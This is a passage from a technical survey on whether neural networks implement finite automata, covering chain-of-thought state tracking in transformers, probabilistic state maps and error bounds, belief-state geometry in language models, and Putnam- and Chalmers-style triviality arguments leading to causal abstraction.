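Liu and colleagues found that transformers could track parity on longer strings if they wrote down intermediate states and their attention favoured recent positions. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines how a transformer uses such written states. The tasks were based on three groups with 60 elements each, including the group of even rearrangements of five objects. The model reads all the letters, then writes the states one by one.

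Patching individual components showed that the feedforward parts of the last few layers do most of the computation of the next state. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in the last feedforward layer to particular next states. Each next state can be reached from 60 combinations of a letter and a previous state. The sets of neurons active on different prompts were nearly identical when the prompts led to the same state, and barely overlapped when they led to different ones.

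This is weaker evidence of an automaton than it sounds, because the last feedforward layer also helps choose the next word. If the model is about to write the same word after two different prompts, it isn't surprising that the same neurons are active.

A test with errors in the written states is more convincing. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted any state except the most recent one, the model's next state was still almost always correct. When they corrupted the most recent one, accuracy fell to 1.7%. In a group, a given letter always takes different states to different states, so a model that applied the transition rule to the wrong state should never get the right answer. The model therefore seems to compute $\delta(q,\sigma)$ from the last written state and the current letter. (After training with such errors, accuracy on them rose to about 90%, so the model must then have recovered the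 true state from somewhere else.)

With written states, the model could learn sequences 100 times as long as its number of layers, but it didn't reliably work beyond the training length. When trained on sequences of up to 20 letters, it was 99% accurate at length 20, 53% at length 23 and 0% at length 30, while an LSTM was perfect throughout. The transition rule doesn't change with length, but the model also has to find the right letter in the input at each step. Zhang and colleagues found attention heads that fetch this letter. A failure of these heads on longer sequences could plausibly explain the drop in accuracy, but the experiments don't establish this.

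Text carries the state only when the state is written in it. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on their variable-shuffling Python sessions. Its accuracy fell as the sessions printed values less often. When the commands rearranged the variables arbitrarily instead of swapping two, the model failed as soon as there were gaps between prints.

### How much depth limits state tracking

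Mozer and colleagues argue that transformers need recurrence, and that written reasoning is a wasteful substitute for it. In one of their examples, someone takes out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash took "bank" to mean a river bank, but it then replied that the bank very likely had a cash machine. An earlier study they cite found that a model settled on a meaning only in its deeper layers. The shallow layers at later positions have no access to this result, so they may start again from the more common meaning. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models are much less prone to this error.

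They also argue that running the same layers several times doesn't remove the limit. The looped transformer still processes all positions in parallel, so the state still moves to a higher layer with each letter, and looping only adds more layers. A model that can update an arbitrary state indefinitely has to process its training sequences in order, which makes training slower.

Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that the depth limit is less severe for finite automata than this argument suggests. Each input segment induces a function from states to states, and that function doesn't get larger as the segment gets longer, so depth logarithmic in the input length is enough. The argument is stronger when the state is so complex that two updates can't be combined into one compact function.

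Depth alone is therefore unlikely to explain many of the failures. Eight rounds of pairwise composition would cover the longest training problems in StateBench, yet transformers didn't fully learn the general problems. Training seems to be the main obstacle. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites earlier work in which transformers had difficulty learning functions sensitive to many of their inputs. Starting training with problems where fewer steps matter made almost no difference.

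Feeding internal vectors back into the model is another way around the limit. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) adds this feedback to two-layer transformers that track rearrangements of five objects. When trained sequentially, the transformers solved the task at every length in the training range, but a version trained with a non-recurrent teacher failed beyond that range. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) have a model write short thoughts while it reads and add them to the input that follows. This model worked on sequences longer than those in its training data.

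### Which maps hold at every length

A transformer on a real computer has fixed numerical precision, which makes an exact analysis possible. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. Such a transformer is a finite machine that never returns to a state it has left. The machine's states describe what the cache has accumulated, and the network never removes anything from the cache. The number of states is finite because a sum with too many positive terms overflows, after which further terms make no difference.

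This rules out computing parity for all input lengths, as with the r-trivial machines described earlier, because repeated 1s must eventually leave such a machine stuck in one state.

Henry and colleagues also prove that if two of these transformers agree on every string up to a certain length $C$, they agree on every string, so a finite test can settle whether they always agree. The reason is that a machine can run both transformers and move to a permanent "disagree" state at the first difference. This machine never returns to a state it has left either. If some string leads to "disagree", we can delete the letters that leave the state unchanged and still get there. The remaining string is no longer than the longest chain of different states, which has length at most $C$.

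For a two-letter alphabet, one formula for $C$ is $(rL+1)(rL+2)/2$, where $L$ is the number of layers in the deeper transformer and $r$ depends on the number format. With $r=10$ and $L=2$, this gives 231. In realistic formats, $r$ is so large that nobody could run the test. If the precision can grow with the input, no computable formula for $C$ exists.

The results on transformers therefore differ in how far their maps reach.

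| Result | What the map acts on | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues' theorem | the cache | all lengths, but only for machines that never return to a state |
| Liu and colleagues' logarithmic-depth construction | segment vectors | up to a length that the depth determines |
| Liu and colleagues' constant-depth construction | counts and recent letters | any chosen length, but counters need a wider network for longer strings |
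| Li and colleagues' trained models | segment vectors (indirect evidence) | about 100 permutations |
| Adriaensen and Maene's parity networks | top-layer vectors | about 17 letters |
| Zhang and colleagues' trained models | the last written state | about 20 letters |

Only the first row gives a homomorphism for a single network at every length, and it comes from a theorem about a class of networks. None of the experiments proves that a trained transformer has one. Adriaensen and Maene's networks for the all-1s language come closest, since they and their extracted machines made no errors at length 100, but they were tested only on a sample of strings.

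Written states seem to offer the best chance of such a proof. Suppose the text alternates between letters and states, so that the model needs only the last written state and the letter after it. For parity, there are four combinations to check. If the model gets all four right, and we can prove that the rest of the text never affects its answer, reading off the last written state is a homomorphism at every length. The second condition is hard to prove because attention gives at least a little weight to every earlier position.

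## Approximate and probabilistic state maps

A homomorphism must hold exactly at every state, and trained networks rarely meet that condition. Many tasks are also random. For example, a language model estimates which words are likely to come next, and there is no single right answer. Handling these problems requires automata whose steps involve chance and a way to measure how far a state map is from exact.

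### Machines with random steps

At each step, a transducer reads an input, emits an output and moves to a new state, and both the output and the new state can be random. When it reads input $a$ in state $s$, it emits $o$ and moves to $s'$ with probability $\kappa(s', o \mid s, a)$. Each possible start state also has a probability. An automaton is a transducer in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1. A transducer with only one possible input is a hidden Markov model (HMM), called "hidden" because an observer sees only the outputs, not the states.

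Cifuentes defines homomorphisms between transducers. If two machines share inputs and outputs, a surjective map $\psi$ from the states of the first to the states of the second must satisfy

$$\kappa_2(q, o \mid \psi(s), a) = \sum_{s' :\, \psi(s') = q} \kappa_1(s', o \mid s, a)$$

for all $s$, $a$, $q$ and $o$, and the start probabilities must match in the same way. Two states in one class may move to different individual states, as long as they have the same chance of entering each class with each output. This is the congruence condition with probabilities added.

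Suppose a counter modulo 4 misses each 1 in its input with probability 0.1 and outputs whether its count is odd. Merging counts 0 and 2, and counts 1 and 3, maps it exactly to a parity machine with the same miss probability. If the counter instead misses a 1 with probability 0.12 at count 2 and 0.1 at the other counts, counts 0 and 2 no longer behave alike, so the map isn't exact for any parity machine. But a parity machine that misses a 1 with probability 0.11 in state "even" and 0.1 in state "odd" has transition probabilities within 0.01 of the counter's.

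An $\varepsilon$-homomorphism allows errors of this kind. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Cifuentes requires the two sides of the equation, as distributions over next states and outputs, to be within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other for every state and input. The start distributions must also be within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The map from the uneven counter is therefore a 0.01-homomorphism.

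The definition takes the worst case over all states, including those the machine rarely visits. A map that fails completely at one rare state therefore has $\varepsilon = 1$, even if it is perfect everywhere else. Cifuentes lists this as a limitation and suggests a looser definition for future work.

### How errors add up

If a map with error $\varepsilon_1$ is followed by a map with error $\varepsilon_2$, the combined map has error at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. Merging outcomes never increases total variation distance, so the first error can't grow when the second map merges more states. The bound then follows from the triangle inequality.

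Errors add over time as well. Compare the two machines' joint distributions over the outputs so far and the current state of the smaller machine. They start at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and each step adds at most $\varepsilon$, so after $n$ steps they are at most $(n+1)\varepsilon$ apart. Cifuentes then discounts the distant future by weighting the difference after $n$ steps by $\gamma^n$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The total difference in behaviour is at most

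$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n (n+1)\,\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this is 0.1, on a scale that runs up to 9.

Without discounting, there is no such bound. Cifuentes gives a pair of small machines whose behaviours are at the maximum distance of 1 for every $\varepsilon > 0$. A simpler pair also shows that there is no bound. Each machine has one state and no choice of input. The first always emits 0, while the second emits 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Sending one state to the other is an $\varepsilon$-homomorphism. But the first machine produces $n$ zeros in a row with probability 1, and the second does so with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so their distributions over strings of length $n$ are $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ apart. Here are the distances for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

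| Steps | Bound from the one-step error | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.99995 |

A smaller $\varepsilon$ only delays the divergence.

This distance concerns the whole record of outputs, and a large value isn't always serious. In the example, the second machine still emits the expected letter 99.9% of the time at every step. A parity machine is less forgiving, because one overlooked 1 makes every later answer wrong until it overlooks another. If it overlooks each 1 with probability $p$, its answer after $n$ 1s is right with probability

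$$\frac{1 + (1-2p)^n}{2}.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 1s, that is 57%, little better than guessing. The same one-step error can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on whether later inputs erase errors in the machine's state.

### Networks that correct small errors

The errors so far are wrong moves of the abstract machine. A network also has errors in its real-valued state, and it may remove these before they cause a wrong move. Suppose that each step multiplies an existing error by at most $c$ and adds a new error of at most $d$. If $c$ is below 1, the total never exceeds

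$$d + cd + c^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-c}.$$

The $\tanh$ parity neuron from earlier is an example. With inputs of exactly ±1, each step shrinks any difference between two states in the same band to at most 0.35 of its size, so disturbances of up to 0.01 per step never move the state more than about 0.015 from its undisturbed value. Each undisturbed step also lands at least 0.036 inside the band's edges, so a disturbance of 0.01 can't push the state out. The map to the parity machine therefore remains exact at every length, even though the state's numerical value is slightly off.

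If $c$ is 1, as in the quarter-turn network, errors accumulate. If $c$ is above 1, as in Kolen's doubling system, they grow exponentially. A small one-step error in a network's vectors is therefore good evidence for a state map only if the network also contracts differences within each class.

### What noise lets a network compute

Even a contracting network tolerates only small disturbances. Gaussian noise is usually small but has no upper limit, so it will eventually push the parity neuron into the wrong band.

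Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that arbitrarily small noise reduces analog systems, including recurrent networks, to the power of finite automata. The theorem concerns reliable recognition, which means that the probability of a wrong answer stays below some fixed level under one half for strings of every length. Roughly, the state space is bounded and noise blurs nearby states together, so only finitely many states can stay distinguishable. The theorem generalizes Casey's corollary about networks with noisy states.

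The second theorem, from Maass and Sontag (1999), *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distributions Cannot Recognize Arbitrary Regular Languages*, is stricter. It applies to noise that can carry the network from any state to a large part of its state space. A network with such noise can recognise a language only if, for some fixed $k$, the last $k$ letters of any longer string determine whether the string is in the language. The language of strings ending in two 1s meets this condition, but parity and the latch do not.

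Suppose that at each step, whatever state the network is in, noise gives it at least probability $c$ of moving to a state drawn from the same fixed distribution. Each step then removes at least a fraction $c$ of the difference between the state distributions that any two pasts lead to, so at most $(1-c)^k$ of that difference remains after $k$ steps. Letters far enough in the past therefore have too little influence to change the answer reliably.

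The theorem rules out a parity network that works at every input length under Gaussian noise, but the noise may erase the stored parity very slowly. If noise flips the parity neuron's sign with probability one in a billion per step, the formula above still gives 99.9% accuracy after a million letters.

### Histories with the same predictions

A network with deterministic behaviour should map onto the minimal automaton, whose states are the Myhill–Nerode classes. When outputs are random, the target machine's states are instead classes of histories, where a history is the inputs and outputs so far. Two histories are predictively equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all future outputs, whatever inputs follow. Equivalent histories stay equivalent after the same input and output, so the equivalence classes form the states of a transducer. Researchers call this machine the $\varepsilon$-transducer,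 but the $\varepsilon$ does not refer to error, so "canonical predictive machine" is a clearer name.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) came to this machine in *AI in a vat* while looking for ways to simplify the simulated worlds in which developers test AI agents before deployment. An agent sees only how its actions lead to outcomes, so, like a brain in a vat, it can't distinguish between worlds that produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Developers can therefore use whichever of these worlds is most convenient.

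A model is predictive if its state holds no information about future outputs beyond what the history already gives. Merging equivalent states provably turns every predictive model of a behaviour into the canonical machine, which is therefore the smallest predictive model. The state map $\psi$ sends each state $s$ to the equivalence class of the histories that can lead to it. These histories are all equivalent because, if a predictive model can be in state $s$ after history $h$, future outputs from $s$ must have the same distribution as future outputs after $h$.

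Models that aren't predictive may have no common minimum. In an example from Cifuentes, a machine first emits a dollar sign, and then emits either 0 forever or 1 forever, each with probability 1/2. Its two possible inputs don't affect these probabilities. Here are two machines with this behaviour.

- The first machine has three states. It tosses the coin while emitting the dollar sign, and moves to a state that always emits 0 or one that always emits 1.
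- The second machine tosses two coins while emitting the dollar sign and remembers both. The next input selects one of the coins, and the machine repeats that coin's result forever.

An observer can't tell the two machines apart, because either coin is fair. But when the second machine's coins disagree, it is in a state that emits 0 after one input and 1 after the other, and the first machine has no such state. Cifuentes proves that no machine can receive approximate maps from both with an error below one half.

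The canonical predictive machine for this behaviour has four states: before the dollar sign, just after it, "always 0" and "always 1". The first machine needs only three, because it fixes the result of the coin flip before any output reveals it. A machine that generates a sequence can therefore be smaller than any machine that predicts it.

When a recurrent network reads a sequence and predicts what comes next, its state depends only on the history, not on any hidden random choices. If its predictions are exactly right after every history, its reachable states must therefore map onto the canonical predictive machine. This is the probabilistic counterpart of Knorozova and Ronca's Proposition 2.

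Rosas and colleagues describe another way to get a minimal machine, by letting the "probabilities" inside it be negative. Its state is then just a vector. Each input–output pair multiplies the vector by a matrix, and a final linear step gives the probability of the outputs. Such a machine can always be reduced to a smaller one if it has redundant dimensions, but its hidden states are hard to interpret and can't be simulated by random sampling.

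### When behaviour is only nearly equal

No trained network predicts perfectly, so Cifuentes asks whether machines with nearly equal behaviour must themselves be nearly equal. The answer depends on the kind of machine and on how one measures "nearly". For unrestricted transducers, the answer is no, as the two-coin example shows.

It can also fail for predictive machines. One process is an endless series of fair coin tosses. Another is identical unless its first 20 tosses are all 0, in which case it emits 0 forever. Their distributions never differ by more than $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million. The canonical machine for the fair coin has a single state, which emits 0 half the time. The other process has a state that always emits 0, and any map to the coin's machine must send this state to the single state, with an error of at least one half.

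Cifuentes restores the result by comparing the two behaviours after every possible history, however unlikely. Suppose the same histories are possible in both, and the difference after each one is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is less than half the smallest difference between two states of the target machine, there is an $\varepsilon$-homomorphism from the other canonical machine to the target. This is because two histories that are equivalent in one behaviour differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in the other, which is too little to put them in different states there.

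For machines whose states are vectors, the ordinary undiscounted distance is enough. If the target behaviour needs finitely many dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the minimal vector machine of any behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of the target maps linearly onto the target's, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ times a constant that depends only on the target. Rare histories are less of a problem here because the vector for a history shrinks in proportion to its probability.

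The usual training loss weights each history by how often it occurs, so a trained network with a very low loss could still resemble the process that gets stuck after 20 zeros. Low loss is therefore better evidence for an approximate linear map between vector machines than for a map that is nearly right at every predictive state.

### Networks that generate random sequences

The distinction between generating and predicting helps to explain an experiment by Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025). In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, they fed random numbers to recurrent networks and trained each network to match the output statistics of an HMM with two to five hidden states. One might expect such a network to develop one attractor for each hidden state.

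When Torre and colleagues switched off the random input, every network they examined settled at a single fixed point. With the input on, each network's state moved around a closed orbit, lingering in a few slow regions with different output probabilities and crossing quickly between them. In a network trained on a two-state HMM, two groups of three neurons started the crossings. Silencing a group kept the network in its current region. When the HMM's hidden states formed a chain, adding more states did not add slow regions. The network represented the finer differences by changing how its output layer mapped the orbit to outputs.

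The theorem about canonical machines doesn't apply to these networks, because their state depends on random numbers that the outputs don't reveal. They can therefore generate the right statistics through a mechanism quite unlike the HMM's. They also need noise to work, whereas noise can only disrupt the parity neuron.

### Belief states

A network that predicts an HMM's outputs faces a different task. It can't see the hidden state, so the best it can do is to keep track of how probable each hidden state is. This probability distribution is the belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after the letter $x$ Bayes' rule gives

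$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit". An observer who joins at an unknown point first assigns probability 1/3 to each position in the pattern. The first letter can be the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a random bit that came out as 1, with probability 1/6. An observer who sees a 1 therefore expects the next letter to be the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

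| Letters seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next letter is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strings 10 and 01 give the same prediction for the next letter, but they lead to different beliefs. The letter after next is certain to be 0 following 01, but is 0 only a quarter of the time following 10, so a good predictor has to distinguish the two strings.

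For many other HMMs, further letters keep producing new beliefs. The target of the state map is then a machine with infinitely many states, each a probability distribution over the hidden states. With three hidden states, the beliefs are points in a triangle.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on such a process, called Mess3, for which the beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. They used linear regression to predict the belief from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer. The predictions reproduced the fractal, including on data not used to fit the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression predicted the triangle's centre for every input.

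In Mess3, however, the belief and the next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, so this result can't show that the network tracks anything beyond the next letter. A second process provides a better test because many of its 36 belief states have the same next-letter prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the two differ. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-letter predictions much less well (0.31). The regression recovered the beliefs accurately only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. A transformer built by hand solves this task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly, so the linear form isn't inevitable.

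These regressions test whether a network's vectors encode the right state, but they don't test the one-step equation. Here, that equation requires that decoding the belief after the next letter give the same result as decoding it before that letter and then applying Bayes' rule. Shai and colleagues note that they did not test how the network updates its beliefs. A transformer has no running state, so there is no single step to test. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined how the updates work and attributed the geometry to belief updates limited by the architecture.

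Belief states can also split into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so the data did not identify the five parts. A joint belief over all five processes varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained transformer used about 10, with the parts in perpendicular subspaces. When the processes were not quite independent, networks still learned the separate beliefs first, with some loss of accuracy, and added dimensions later. This resembles describing a counter modulo 6 by two smaller counters, except that the networks start with the separate parts even when these are only approximately right.

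### Belief states in pretrained language models

All these networks were trained on HMM data, but large language models can also predict an HMM's outputs from a long enough sample in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs that the models could predict well. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief part of a model's activations with an unrelated belief made its predictions much worse, while replacing it with the correct belief left them about as good as before. The researchers conclude that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction.

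Accuracy is lower in more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable with eight states steered the content of documents. The model's best layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.49. The most probable state according to that layer was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, disagree with the Bayesian interpretation. They tested 12 open models on 75 HMMs and compared the predictions with those of several known algorithms. They also transplanted activations from one sequence into another to see which representations affect the output. In the first few layers of one model, probes could decode the belief well, but transplanting it had no effect when the HMM's hidden state changed slowly and its outputs were noisy. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, every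 transplant failed even though the probes succeeded. The most effective representation overall came from an algorithm that learns, from the prompt, to predict the next letter from the last few. They conclude that language models use short windows of recent letters, even where a longer memory would predict better.

Neither side's interventions settle the matter. Changing a belief also changes the next-letter probabilities that follow from it, and that change alone could explain the effect Balcells and colleagues found. Dai and colleagues' short-window representation consists of scores for the next letter, which are already close to the model's output, so it isn't surprising that transplanting it works well.

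The two accounts are also hard to tell apart for many HMMs, because old letters soon stop affecting the belief and the last few letters nearly determine it. The main model that Balcells and colleagues studied was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. With a three-letter alphabet and a window of four letters, such a predictor is an automaton with 81 states that approximates a belief machine with infinitely many. To separate the accounts, one could compare histories that end in the same letters but imply clearly different beliefs, which a network that tracks beliefs would distinguish and a short-window predictor would not.

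## Telling an explanatory map from a trivial one

A state map can satisfy the homomorphism equation and still explain nothing about the network. The one-state map and the identity map are obvious examples, but the problem is harder to spot when a map looks informative only because its builder put the information there. Philosophers were already debating such maps in the 1980s, when the question was whether the states of a rock could be mapped to those of an automaton.

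### Putnam's rock

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. He was arguing against the view that having a mind consists in running the right automaton. If a rock runs every automaton, that view implies that the rock has a mind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. For an automaton without inputs that alternates between states A and B, it goes as follows.

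1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes, and let $s_1, \dots, s_7$ be the sets of total states that the rock passes through in each minute. By premise 1, these sets do not overlap.
3. Map every state in $s_1, s_3, s_5$ and $s_7$ to A, and every state in $s_2, s_4$ and $s_6$ to B.
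4. Under this map the rock goes through ABABABA, exactly as the automaton does.
5. A system implements an automaton if some map makes the system's state changes mirror the automaton's.
6. Therefore the rock implements the automaton, and the same recipe works for any other automaton without inputs.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the simple mapping account and describes as attractive at first sight but widely thought untenable. The account resembles the one-step equation, except that Putnam's recipe matches only the state changes that actually happen.

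A rock doesn't have the inputs and outputs of a thinking creature, so Putnam made a more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. This version is more worrying for neural networks. If it were true, a network that computes parity would implement the two-state machine, the four-state counter and every other machine that gives the same answers, and looking inside the network could never give us a reason to prefer one of them.

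### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than a match on one run. It must also be true that if the system were in a state that maps to $q$ and received a given input, it would move to a state that maps to the right successor. Putnam's rock fails this test. A slightly different environment would have put it in other states, automaton states that didn't occur on the run have no counterpart in the rock, and nothing determines what the rock would have done with other inputs.

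The homomorphism condition already includes Chalmers's requirement, because its equation must hold for every state in the invariant set and every allowed input. A clock that ignores its input and moves from position 0 to 1, 2, 3 and so on fails this condition for the parity machine, even though we can label its positions to match a single run. On the string 1011 the machine goes through even, odd, odd, even and odd, so we label positions 0 and 3 "even" and positions 1, 2 and 4 "odd". But on 1111 the machine is in "even" after two letters, while the clock is at position 2, which we labelled "odd". Relabelling can't help, because the clock's next position is the same on 0 as on 1, whereas in parity the two letters always lead to different states.

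In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim against Chalmers, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Whatever this implies about minds, a trace does not help explain a network, because it cannot be used to predict the network's behaviour on any other string.

### Maps that do the computing themselves

Chalmers also found systems that meet the stronger requirement too easily. One consists of a clock and a dial, which is any part that stays in the position it is set to. Each dial position gives the clock a separate sequence of states, which is enough to implement every automaton that takes no inputs.

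If the automaton takes inputs, the system needs a dial and an input memory, which is a part that enters a different state for every possible input sequence. The map can then be defined by running the automaton on the sequence recorded in the memory. Chalmers accepts the odd consequence that adding a dial and an input memory to a device that always outputs zero makes it implement a machine that checks whether each input number is prime and then outputs zero regardless.

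A single number can serve as an input memory. Let $h$ start at 1 and update by $h' = 2h + u$, where $u$ is the next bit. On 1011 the state runs through 3, 6, 13 and 27, and 27 in binary is 11011, the initial 1 followed by the whole string. Let $\psi$ count the 1s after the initial one and return "even" or "odd". Each step appends one bit to the record, so the one-step equation holds exactly. The map is also continuous, because whole numbers are isolated points. A map that runs any other automaton on the recorded bits works equally well, as long as every state of that automaton is reachable.

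If the record has to fit into a bounded range, continuity can exclude such maps. The neuron that detects whether the last two letters were both 1 has the rule $h' = (h+2u)/3$. In base three, each step shifts the digits of $h$ one place to the right and puts $2u$ in front, so 1011 leads to 0.2202. Counting the 2s gives parity, and the one-step equation again holds exactly, although nobody built this neuron to track parity. But the strings 1, 10, 100, ... are all odd, and they lead to the states 2/3, 2/9, 2/27, ..., which approach 0. Since $\psi$ maps 0 to even, it isn't continuous, and Knorozova and Ronca's definition excludes it.

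The output condition excludes many other maps, but not the one for Chalmers's zero-output device, because a constant output satisfies the condition for every map. Requiring the automaton to be minimal excludes that map too, since a constant output needs only one state.

One kind of trivial map meets all of these requirements. Suppose the network stores the whole string, as $h' = 2h+u$ does, and its output layer correctly computes the parity of the stored string. The map onto the parity machine is then exact, continuous, output-preserving and minimal. But the recurrent steps only store letters, and the parity is computed entirely in $\psi$. After $n$ letters, applying $\psi$ takes about as much work as running the parity machine on the string. For the $\tanh$ parity neuron, applying $\psi$ only requires checking a sign, whatever the string's length. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall,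 Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* similarly objects to Putnam-style mappings on grounds of computational complexity. It is sensible to also require that the work of applying $\psi$ not grow with the length of the string.

### Several correct maps

Chalmers's remedy was to give the automaton's state internal structure. In a combinatorial state automaton, the state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Each region must also change as the automaton's rules require for every combination of component values. Few physical systems would meet these conditions for a complex automaton.

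It doesn't make the answer unique, however. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes a two-input gate that emits 5–10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, 0–2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and 2.5–5 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if "1" means more than 5 volts, and OR if "1" means more than 2.5 volts. Both descriptions are right for every input, because each is a coarser description of the same three-valued gate. The quarter-turn network likewise maps onto both a counter modulo 4 and the parity machine. So having two correct maps doesn't show that either is trivial.

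Shagrir also discusses Matthias Scheutz's proposal to group physical states using an accepted physical theory, such as circuit theory, before asking which automata the system implements. Neural networks have no equivalent theory for grouping their states, but researchers can still decide which kinds of map to allow before seeing which ones fit.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

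Interpretability researchers now often discuss implementation in terms of causal abstraction. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and fixing its value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this framework to refine Chalmers's account. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ a simpler model. A map $\tau$ translates the network's values into the model's, and $\omega$ translates interventions. The requirement is

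$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must agree with intervening on the simpler model.

For a recurrent network, a homomorphism guarantees this whenever the intervention replaces the whole state with another state from the invariant set, because the equation holds for strings of every length from any such state.

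An interchange intervention takes the replacement value from a run on another input. Suppose the base string is 1011 and the source string is 11. After two letters the base run is in "odd" and the source run is in "even". If we put the source's state into the base run and continue with the remaining letters, 11, the parity machine predicts "even".

In a recurrent network, swapping the whole state like this is the same as running the network on 1111, so a new test requires swapping only part of the state. In the two-neuron ReLU network, the base vector at that point is $(1,0)$ and the source vector is $(0,0)$. Swapping only the second neuron changes nothing, and the network still outputs "odd". Swapping only the first neuron fails in another case, where putting its value from $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$ and an output of 2. We can instead change coordinates to the sum $p = x_1+x_2$ and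 the difference $d = x_1-x_2$, and swap only $p$, which turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.5,-0.5)$. The next two 1s then take the network to $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so the output is "even", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation of a network's activations such that swapping a few of the new coordinates has the effect that the simpler model predicts. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the model's prediction. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). No set of neurons matched the variable "the first two are the same", but some of the rotated coordinates did.

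### With unrestricted maps, almost anything fits

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits the change of coordinates to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed in each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with finite strings.
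- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs. Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the input from the activations and so compute every variable of the algorithm. The third ensures that, after a swap, some vector produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. Activations that identify the input are an input memory in Chalmers's sense, and the conclusion closely resembles Putnam's claim about systems with the right behaviour. Geiger and colleagues call the result an even stronger triviality argument.

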